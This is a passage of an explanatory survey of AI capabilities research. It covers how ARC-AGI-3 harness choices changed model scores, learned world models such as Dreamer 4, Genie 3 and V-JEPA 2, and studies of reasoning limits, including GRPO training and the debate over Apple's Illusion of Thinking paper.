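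ARC Prize found that Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory too soon, while GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any theory. In a game based on reflections, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then went back to other ideas. ARC Prize had to use a separate setup to get explanations from GPT-5.5, so the model's replays may not exactly match its scored runs.

The test also had a problem, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, leaving it only its past moves and brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. A model in this position would naturally keep returning to questions it had already settled.

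OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products. The model kept its reasoning, and when the context grew too long, the software summarized it instead of deleting the oldest part. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI also estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score 48%. The company has an interest in both results, but the comparison shows that some of the earlier failures came from the harness.

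### One model, two scores

Scores then rose quickly even without these changes. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on games that ARC Prize does not publish, compared with 0.50% for the best model in March.

Astra also scored 99.9% on these games with a different harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the two harnesses the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, the model has to select what to write in the visible notes that carry over to later moves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarizes long conversations, much as OpenAI had recommended in July.

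The choice of harness mattered more than how much the model reasoned. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including with reasoning turned off. With the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. It did better with that harness when it used no reasoning (35.2%) than when it used a little (17.5%). This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

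The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all play under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes reports, including TNW's own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored with the Standard harness. With the same harness, the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

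The Provider Adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, since human testers didn't lose their train of thought after every move. It also contained no strategies for the games, unlike some harnesses that researchers built earlier. One of those raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another, so it had not made the model a better learner in general. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI offers for any long task, and Astra did well on nearly all the games.

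Astra also learned the games in few actions. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people. It had expected AI to need much more exploration than people, even in games it could solve.

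The count of actions leaves out money. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses. The count also leaves out everything the model learned in training, which Chollet's formula would include under priors. The private games differ from the public ones, but an outside tester cannot check how many similar games a developer used for practice. Astra's result is therefore strong evidence that a trained model can learn an unfamiliar game from little experience, but much weaker evidence that it learns as efficiently as a person by Chollet's full measure.

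ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. By contrast, a new manager who changes a shop's prices may wait months for a result and still not know whether the prices caused it.

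## World models: predicting what actions will do

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people and animals use a "small-scale model" of reality in their heads to predict what their actions will do. They can try out several actions in the model and carry out only the best one. A shop manager with a reliable model of customers, for example, could predict their reaction to a new price without waiting months to see it. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the current interest in world models back to Craik's proposal.

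The main advantage of a world model is that it lets a system rule out bad actions without trying them. A robot learning by trial and error to carry a full cup across a crowded table would spill it many times. If it could predict where each movement would take the cup, it could compare a hundred paths and try only one. It could also plan a path across a table it had never seen, provided that cups behaved the same way there. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2023), in *AI's challenge of understanding the world*, notes that people also use mental models to consider things that didn't happen, such as failing to stop a car in time.

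Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, says in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that AI researchers have used world models since the 1950s. SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s, used a handmade model to answer questions about blocks on a table, such as whether a pyramid can support a block. Researchers could not extend such models to more realistic settings.

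By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on world models, arguing that "the world is its own best model". A robot could keep looking around and reacting. Suwandi notes in *No World Model, No General AI* that the later success of agents with no explicit world model supports Brooks. His approach works well when looking is easy and mistakes do little harm, but it is a poor way to find out whether a cup would survive a fall, because the robot has to drop it. Neural networks revived world models because they can learn them from data.

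### What people mean by the term

In its strictest sense, a world model predicts the next situation from the current one and an action:

next state = *f*(current state, action)

Researchers and companies also use the name for systems that do only part of this, or something rather different:

| System | What it takes in | What it produces | Can an agent use it to compare actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
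| Video generator | A description or some opening frames | A plausible video | Not directly, because it takes no actions |
| 3D scene generator, such as World Labs' Marble | A description | A scene with a consistent layout | Only to find out where things are |
| Interactive simulator, such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3 | Earlier frames and a user's action | The next frame | Yes, if something else proposes and judges the actions |
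| Model inside an agent, as in Dreamer 4 | A compressed description of the situation and an action | The next compressed description, often with a predicted reward | Yes |
| Mental map | A starting point and a destination | The connections between them | Yes, for finding a route |

A video can look convincing even if its generator keeps no consistent record of the scene. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* describes a video in which a dog runs behind a love seat and its collar disappears, then the love seat becomes a sofa. Each frame plausibly follows the one before it, but an agent could not rely on this generator to find the collar.

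### Practising inside a learned simulator

The Dreamer systems, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, use a learned model as a place to practise. The method works roughly like this:

1. A network learns from recordings of a game. It compresses each frame into a list of numbers and learns to predict the next list, along with any reward, from the current list and the player's action.
2. Starting from a recorded situation, a second network, called the policy, chooses an action. The world model predicts the result, the policy chooses again, and this continues for many steps without running the game.
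3. Reinforcement learning makes the actions that led to high predicted rewards more likely.
4. The policy then plays the real game.

Dreamer 4, released in September 2025, learned Minecraft from recordings of people playing it. According to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026), it could then mine diamonds, which takes thousands of actions to gather materials, make tools and explore. Every game starts in a newly generated world, so the agent could not just memorize a route. But because it learned from a large amount of human play, the result is weaker evidence that an agent could master an unfamiliar world from scratch.

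A learned simulator could help with tasks that Patel considers hard to practise, because developers can restart it from the same point as often as they like. But the policy also learns from the simulator's errors. If the simulator wrongly predicts that hitting a certain wall produces diamonds, reinforcement learning will teach the policy to hit that wall. Even a rare error can badly distort the policy, because training favours the actions with the highest predicted reward.

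### Generating a world as the user moves

Genie 3 generates worlds that a user can explore. The user types a description, such as snowy mountains at dusk, and the model generates an opening view. When the user presses a key, the model generates the next frame from the key press and the earlier frames. It repeats this quickly, so the user can wander through the world for several minutes and trigger events such as rain.

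To train such a model, developers need to know which actions caused which changes, but most online videos don't record this. The first Genie, from 2024, learned its own set of actions. One part of the network compared successive frames and assigned the change one of a few codes. Another part predicted the next frame from the earlier frames and that code. Because there were so few codes, each had to represent a common kind of change, such as a character moving left. A user could then control the character by choosing a code.

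Genie 3 has no goals and does not choose actions, though an agent can practise in the worlds it generates. Hafner makes this distinction between a world model and an agent when he describes Dreamer 4 as an agent with a world model inside it.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

Yann LeCun thinks a world model should predict a compressed description of what is missing or comes next, rather than every pixel. His joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, does this, so it can ignore details that are impossible to predict and useless for planning. Similarly, someone who sees a glass fall expects it to break but doesn't predict where each piece will land.

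Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a model of this kind on more than a million hours of internet video. During training, the program hides parts of each clip and minimizes:

loss = ‖*P*(Δ, *E*(*x*)) − sg(*Ē*(*y*))‖₁

Here *y* is the full clip and *x* is the clip with parts removed. The encoder *E* turns the visible parts into lists of numbers. The predictor *P* uses these lists and markers Δ for the locations of the gaps to predict the lists for the hidden parts. *Ē* is a slowly changing copy of the encoder that provides the target lists. The bars with a small 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. If the prediction for one part is (0.2, 0.9) and the target is (0.5, 0.7), the loss is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

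If the encoder turned every video into (0, 0), the predictor could always output (0, 0) and the loss would be zero, but the model would have learned nothing. Researchers call this representation collapse. To discourage it, training treats the target as fixed, so it cannot reduce the loss by changing the target directly. The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", marks this in the formula. After each step, the weights of the copy *Ē* move slightly towards the encoder's, for example by combining 99.9% of their old values with 0.1% of the encoder's. This works in practice, although a collapsed model would still have a loss of zero.

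A JEPA model has to discard details before anyone knows which ones it will need, as an agent does when it summarizes its context. A hairline crack in a cup hardly affects most predictions, but it matters a great deal to a robot about to pour in boiling water. According to Huxiu's Chinese digest of an English article, Randall Balestriero, who has worked on JEPA with LeCun, considers the biggest unknown to be how to tell whether the information a model keeps is useful. Hafner doubts that such heavy compression is best. The two approaches still overlap, because Dreamer 4 learns to reconstruct pixels but makes its predictions in a compressed space.

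### Choosing an action by predicting its result

V-JEPA 2 cannot control a robot after watching videos, because it has not learned what a robot's commands do. Assran and colleagues therefore froze its encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm. The predictor takes the current picture, the arm's position and a proposed movement, and predicts the representation of the next picture. The researchers call this version V-JEPA 2-AC. A person sets the goal by supplying a picture of the desired result, and the robot then plans as follows:

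1. The encoder converts the current picture and the goal picture into representations.
2. The planner proposes several hundred random movements, or sequences of movements.
3. The predictor works out the representation that each one would lead to.
4. The planner measures how far each result is from the goal, using the same sum of absolute differences as in training.
5. It proposes new movements close to the best ones and repeats the comparison several times.
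6. The robot makes the first movement of the best plan, takes a new picture and starts again.

The team tested this on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. Octo, the system they compared it with, learns to copy demonstrations without using a world model to plan. The figures below combine ten attempts in each laboratory:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
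| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

These figures are rough because each comes from only 20 attempts, but the advantage appears on nearly every task. Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, a video generator they had adapted to take robot actions. It needed four minutes for each action and never succeeded in picking up an object and placing it. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds per action, even though it considered ten times as many movements. This is good evidence that predicting compressed representations can greatly reduce the computation needed for planning.

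For longer tasks, such as picking up a cup and putting it down elsewhere, the researchers helped the robot by giving it separate pictures of the cup in its grip, near the destination and in its final place. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. In the comparison with Cosmos, both systems planned only one action ahead. Longer plans are difficult because each prediction becomes the input to the next, so errors accumulate. The number of possible plans also multiplies with every extra step, as it does for an agent exploring by trial and error.

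In a 2022 position paper, LeCun proposed a larger design that might deal with this. It has six modules. Perception estimates the current situation, the world model predicts what will follow, and an actor proposes actions. A cost module scores the predicted results, using both built-in drives and a critic that learns to estimate future costs. Short-term memory stores situations and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task. As in Soar, people design the modules, but here the system learns most of its knowledge.

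V-JEPA 2-AC has perception, a world model and a simple way of searching for actions, which it compares only by how close their predicted results are to the goal picture. It lacks a configurator, a learned critic and the hierarchy that LeCun wants, in which high levels predict the results of large steps and lower levels fill in the details. A robot making tea could first plan to boil water and fetch a cup, and only later plan the movements of its fingers. Hafner also considers longer-term prediction the main thing that current systems lack.

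LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which raised more than $1 billion in 2026 to build systems based on world models. Transformer reports that its supporters hope to apply the same kind of prediction to office work, such as launching a product in a new market, but the robot experiments are still far from that.

### Telling possible events from impossible ones

Researchers can also test a world model's knowledge of physics without having it act. Infants look longer at some events that seem to break physical laws, and psychologists use this to study what infants expect. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea to test models with 1,416 short computer-generated videos. Each scene comes in four versions, two possible and two impossible. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick in the way. The ball can roll straight on only if there is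 no brick, so a model cannot pass by judging the ball's movement alone. Other scenes test whether a model can detect objects that stop existing while hidden, change shape, or jump between positions.

Bordes and colleagues used prediction error as a measure of surprise in models that predict video, and expected it to be higher for impossible events. They asked language models that accept video whether each event was plausible. People got 96.4% right on the main set, where guessing would give 50%. V-JEPA 2 got 57.5%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 55.6% and GPT-4o 53.8%. The models' scores overstate their performance because the researchers ran them with several settings and reported the best result.

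The original V-JEPA scored 98.3% on the first version of IntPhys but only 53.8% on this one. The new scenes look more realistic, often have moving cameras and hide objects for longer. The predictive models usually process only 16 to 32 frames at a time, so some failures may come from short memory or poor vision rather than a failure to model physics. This is one reason to take seriously Khoja and Hiscott's expectation that ordinary engineering would raise the scores. The language models in the 2025 results are also several generations old.

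Much of the newer work uses probes, small classifiers that learn to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers while the network's weights stay fixed. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) counted a scene as correct only if both possible clips scored as more plausible than both impossible ones. Random scores would achieve this in one scene out of six. The best probe succeeded on 73.9% of scenes, using the internal states of VideoMAE, a model that fills in hidden pixels. V-JEPA 2 reached 66.0%, but this varied widely between training runs. A simpler probe of the same VideoMAE model reached only 31.4%, so the result depends heavily on the probe used.

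Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, used a simple probe to judge each clip separately. It judged 57.9% of clips correctly with V-JEPA 2 and 49.2% with a later version of VideoMAE. These scores are not comparable with those of Punzo and colleagues, but neither set gives much support to the idea that predicting representations is clearly better than predicting pixels.

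Hristov and colleagues also challenged the use of prediction error as a measure of surprise. In their videos, a ball fell towards either a solid platform or a hole, then either stopped at platform level or kept falling. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, even on the solid platform, where a ball would normally stop. When the researchers set a fixed threshold for calling an event impossible, the model wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos. In another test, of a smaller V-JEPA 2, repeating a single still frame increased the error, while changing the colours throughout a clip reduced it. A model can therefore contain some information about physics even if its prediction error is a poor guide to what is physically possible.

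Video generators can also contain information about physics and still produce videos that break physical laws. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran three generators backwards on videos from two older tests to recover the internal states that would have produced those videos. Probes of the best generator separated possible from impossible videos 81% of the time, compared with 71% for a version of V-JEPA 2. Probes of the compressed video that goes into the generators did no better than chance, so the generators must have computed this information themselves. Esmati and colleagues also cite studies in which generators faced with unfamiliar motion copied the closest example from their training.

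Language models with vision also tend to recognize objects better than they understand what the objects will do. *PhysVista* (2026) found that they identified the content of videos well but only partly understood physical states, changes and plausibility. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) asked models more than 3,300 questions that required numerical answers, and found that they relied more on facts learned in training than on the video. Such a model might give the usual speed of a car without measuring how fast the one in the video is moving.

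### Maps inside language models

Some researchers say that language models have no world models and have only learned which words tend to go together. One of the best-known pieces of evidence is a language model that researchers at Harvard and MIT trained on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi journeys. Quanta Magazine reports that it could give nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan. But when the researchers closed 1% of the streets at random, its performance fell sharply.

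A driver with an accurate map could find a route around the closed street. The model seems to have learned a huge number of local rules instead, such as which turn usually comes next on the way to a certain place. These rules worked on familiar journeys, so ordinary test journeys would not have revealed that they did not add up to a consistent map of the streets.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. Probes could still read the state of each square from the model's internal activations. When the researchers changed those activations to represent a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the new board. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that simple probes could recover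 the approximate latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Llama 2 models as they processed the places' names.

The Othello result is stronger evidence of a world model than coordinates found with a probe, because it shows that the network used the information. The probe shows only that the network contains the coordinates. A model could place Paris and Lyon correctly on a globe and still be unable to plan a detour between them. Gurnee's later work on Claude also found representations that affect reasoning, as the swap from Spanish to French showed, but it did not test whether they form a consistent picture of a place.

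The claim that language models have no world models is therefore wrong, if a partial and unreliable model counts. The taxi study also tested a model that had learned only from directions, so its results are weak evidence of how well a current reasoning model would plan a detour with a street map in its context. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a trained model can work out the rules of a small, unfamiliar world. But Othello is a small world too. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* points out that people can play a full game of Othello with pen and paper, but cannot sweep a floor or wash dishes that way.

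### A name for whatever is missing

Mitchell agrees that compressed models an agent can use for simulation are important. But according to Huxiu, she objects that people now use "world model" to mean whatever current AI systems lack. Researchers have not agreed on what such a model should represent, or shown that knowledge of the physical world would produce general intelligence. She also thinks that today's systems are poor at detecting gaps in their knowledge, and that a world model would fix this only if it were designed to estimate its own uncertainty.

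The claim that AGI needs a world model can't be tested if every failure counts as evidence that one is missing. It would be more useful if it specified which predictions a system has to make and how far ahead. The cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum argues that people switch between several world models depending on the task, including some that represent other people's minds. He doubts that making current world models larger will reproduce this. A household robot has to predict when a cup will tip over, while a shop manager has to predict how customers will respond to a price. V-JEPA 2's success with cups gives little reason to think that the same training would help a system predict customers' responses.

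## Reasoning through problems not seen before

Reasoning means working out something new from what one already knows, and the invoice agent would need several kinds. Deduction draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are. If Sydney is ten hours ahead of London, then at 8 a.m. on Tuesday in Sydney it is still Monday in London. Induction infers a general rule from cases. If all 40 wrong invoices went to customers in Sydney, the next wrong one probably will too. Abduction infers the most likely explanation. A server that keeps London time explains the pattern better than 40 separate typing errors. Causal reasoning works out what an action would change. The wrong invoices may all carry the company's new logo, but removing the logo would not correct the dates.

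A problem made of easy steps can still be hard if it combines them in an unfamiliar way. If a solver knows 100 operations and a problem needs five of them in the right order, there are 100⁵, or 10 billion, possible sequences, and training can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Small error rates also compound, so a solver that gets each step right 99% of the time will get through 50 steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

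Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, call the ability to build such new combinations out-of-distribution reasoning. *Composition Collapse* (2026) tested models only on problems whose individual facts they already knew reliably, and the models still often failed to combine those facts. Two models with nearly the same knowledge of the facts could differ sharply in how well they combined them. Problems with the same number of steps but different structure had failure rates up to 66 percentage points apart, so the number of steps was not the main difficulty.

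### Training a model to write out its steps

A Transformer does about the same amount of computation for every token, since each one passes through the same layers. If it has to answer 17 × 24 immediately, all the arithmetic must happen in one pass. If it first writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, each step is easy and the text keeps the intermediate results, so only one addition remains. This is the basic advantage of a chain of thought. In 2022 researchers found that showing a model worked examples, or just adding "Let's think step by step" to the question, often led to better answers.

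Developers then trained models to produce longer and better chains. They could have collected more worked solutions from people, but these are expensive, and a model that imitates them may never find a better method. The Chinese company DeepSeek instead used reinforcement learning with a verifier. Its method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same question, as simpler methods do, and then divides the difference by how much the rewards vary. The result for answer *i* is its advantage, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes as:

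*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model gives four answers and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The program uses these advantages to update the weights. To keep training stable, it limits how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability, and it adds a penalty if the model moves too far from an earlier version of itself. Older methods needed a second network to estimate how well the model should do on each question. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so training takes less computation.

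*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right. If two of four answers are right, each right one gets an advantage of 1. If one answer in 64 is right, it gets about 7.9, so a lucky guess on a very hard question can have a large effect.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, applied GRPO to a pretrained model without first showing it any worked solutions. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and the right format, and did not depend on how the model reasoned. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew from hundreds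 to thousands of tokens during training, although nobody had rewarded length. It began checking its work and trying other approaches, and at one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added more training stages before releasing the finished model, R1.

It is less clear how much of this was new ability. Reinforcement learning may mostly have made the model more likely to use good reasoning it could already produce occasionally. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving ordinary models enough attempts to use as many tokens as reasoning models. Both kinds found a correct answer about equally often on an older set of mathematics problems, but the reasoning models did better on AIME 2024 and had a larger lead on AIME 2025. The newer problems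 may have required better reasoning, or fewer of them may have leaked into the training data. The researchers could not tell which, which was partly why they turned to puzzles.

### Many attempts and one answer

A model can use extra computation to write a longer chain of thought or to make more attempts. If each attempt has probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

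1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With a 5% success rate and 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. But on average two or three of the 50 answers will be right, and the user still has to find them. Software tests or a proof checker make this easy. Without them, the system might take a vote among the answers, which works when the right answer is the most common one. If the right answer comes up 5% of the time and a particular wrong answer 20% of the time, the wrong one will probably win, and more attempts will make that more likely. Voting raised the AIME score of DeepSeek's first model from 77.9% to 86.7%.

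*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured both effects. The share of real software faults in a test set that a model could fix rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. If every fault had offered the same 15.9% chance, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. But the model had almost no chance of fixing some faults, so the formula works for a single problem but not for an average success rate over many. Without an automatic verifier, answers were chosen by voting or by a second model's ratings, and results stopped improving much after several hundred attempts. Land's ARC-AGI-2 system had a similar problem when its judges failed to choose correct answers.

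### Combining networks with exact rules

Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network with a program that follows exact rules. In mathematics, the program is often a proof checker such as Lean. Someone writes the theorem in Lean's formal language, and the network proposes a proof. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results, so the network's mistakes don't produce false theorems. If a step fails, the network can use the error message to try again. AlphaProof generated its millions of practice proofs in much this way.

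The exact program can also do some of the reasoning. In AlphaGeometry, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2024, a symbolic engine derives everything it can from the facts in a geometry problem. If that doesn't prove the theorem, a language model suggests adding a point or line to the diagram, and the engine tries again. The language model helps because the engine, though reliable, has no good way to choose among endless possible additions. A language model that writes and runs code is a simpler and much more common neurosymbolic system.

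Exact checking works only when people have stated the problem exactly and correctly. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly writes "odd numbers" instead of "primes". Lean would accept a proof of this trivial theorem, so a mathematician still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. Many problems, including most decisions about people or businesses, have no exact statement.

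### The record on hard problems

Each ARC puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to infer by induction from just a few examples. ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's original set from 2019, is now nearly solved. ARC Prize has verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents per puzzle. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, scores rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 95.0% in September 2026. The later figure is OpenAI's own, for GPT-6 Astra. Developers have had time to train on many puzzles of this type, so a high score is now weaker evidence that a model can handle something truly unfamiliar than it would have been in 2019. Astra's success with the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 makes it less likely that practice fully explains the high scores.

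FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems from the research institute Epoch AI, with answers that a program can check. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 research-level problems. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. According to the Chinese news site QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different sets, and the errors may have lowered the first score, but they can explain only a small part of the increase.

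Problems that nobody has solved are a better test of new reasoning, since no solution can be in the training data. In September 2026 OpenAI published an unreleased model's argument that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down within a finite time. OpenAI presents this as settling one of the Millennium Prize Problems, but Koplow and colleagues still describe it as a claimed solution. In October the company released 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same model, many with proofs in Lean.

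The Lean proofs are the easiest to trust because anyone can run the checker, although someone must also confirm that the formal statements match the intended theorems. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians have to check those by reading the arguments, which can take months for a long proof. Even if only the formally checked results are correct, the model has produced a substantial amount of new deduction. Checking the proofs does not establish how important the theorems are.

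### The Illusion of Thinking

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published the best-known evidence that reasoning models have a basic limit. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *N* disks, this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In the other two, the solver swaps rows of checkers or rearranges stacks of blocks. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times without tools. A simulator checked every move.

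On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On puzzles beyond a certain size, both scored almost zero. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle barely helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but only four in River Crossing. The researchers suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the model may have had little chance to learn them.

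*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, made several objections. The most damaging was that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so Apple had marked models as failing puzzles that were impossible to solve. Lawsen also argued that models cut their Tower of Hanoi answers short because the list of moves was so long. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks need some 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000, more than the 64,000 allowed. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, though there were only a few trials.

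Apple's researchers removed the impossible puzzles and the largest Tower of Hanoi instances from a revised version of their paper. They replied that models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, far below the token limit, and the first mistake typically came at around move 40. Lawsen concedes that the collapse happens well before the limit but thinks models choose to stop early, which doesn't explain an illegal move at step 40.

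The program that Lawsen asked for is also standard textbook material, so a model could write it from memory. Still, it matters that the models could produce a correct general solution, because it means they knew how to solve the puzzle even though they couldn't reliably carry out the method move by move. A person who had to write out 255 moves without seeing the pegs would probably make a mistake too.

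Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Tower of Hanoi. They asked for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the current position, so the model never had to write a long answer. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), which used the same puzzle, no model reached the output limit. Answer length was therefore not the main cause of the failures.

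When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions of River Crossing, by contrast, the model succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 crossings. This version has an easy repeating solution, because one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others across. Versions with four or five pairs and a boat for three were much harder for the model, because very few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle requires, and Apple's graphs do not establish that there is a single limit on reasoning.

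### What still fails in newer models

Some of the Apple results no longer hold in general. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro produced nearly the shortest possible plans for rearranging blocks, on problems where standard planning programs ran out of computing resources. Its reasoning grew steadily longer with the length of the plan, instead of getting shorter as the puzzles got harder. But *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) found sudden failures. Every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 failed at the fourth level of its Tower of Hanoi test, and every model failed at the fifth level of a puzzle about measuring water with jugs.

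Koplow and colleagues designed a task that separates knowing a method from carrying it out. A hidden formula turns each row of 0s and 1s into an answer of 0 or 1. The formula has many small terms, each of which can flip the answer. The model receives all the terms found so far and 32 rows of data, and has to find the next term. It works out how the known terms affect each row, cancels their effect, and looks for the three positions, out of 12, that explain what is left. A random guess would be right one time in 220. With 127 known terms, the cancelling alone takes about 2,000 small calculations, and a single mistake changes the data.

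The table shows how many answers were correct:

| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

In a further test, the researchers let two smaller models solve one step with code, then stopped them from running any more code. Although the working program was still in the context, their accuracy on the next step fell to 0.4% or less. As in the Apple tests, having the right method did not help models that had to execute it token by token.

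Language models struggle similarly with long chains of deduction. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, gave eight models sets of facts and if-then rules and asked whether a given statement followed from them. In a problem of depth 20, the longest route from the question back to a fact passes through 20 rules. Only one rule could prove each statement, so the models never had to choose between routes. GPT-5.5 did well up to depth 16 but got only 67% right at depth 20, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the other models scored close to chance beyond depth 10. As the problems grew, several models increasingly answered that the statement could not be proved. An ordinary logic program solves even the largest of these problems in half a second.

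The deeper problems were also longer, up to about 62,000 tokens, so the team ran a second test on four open models to separate the two effects. When the answer was one of the listed facts, accuracy was 99% with a short list and 86% with a list of about 2,600 tokens. At a depth of 10, with a list of that same longer length, accuracy was 68%. Both length and depth therefore make problems harder. Most models could write no more than 64,000 tokens, and a higher limit might have raised the scores.

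Neither study included GPT-6 Astra, which may well solve harder problems before it starts to fail. Training can also change the point at which a model fails. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), reinforcement learning on one type of logic problem brought a model with 4 billion weights to 40% accuracy at depth 28, which only one of six much larger models matched. But the larger models had no special training on those problems, and the smaller one also got worse as depth increased.

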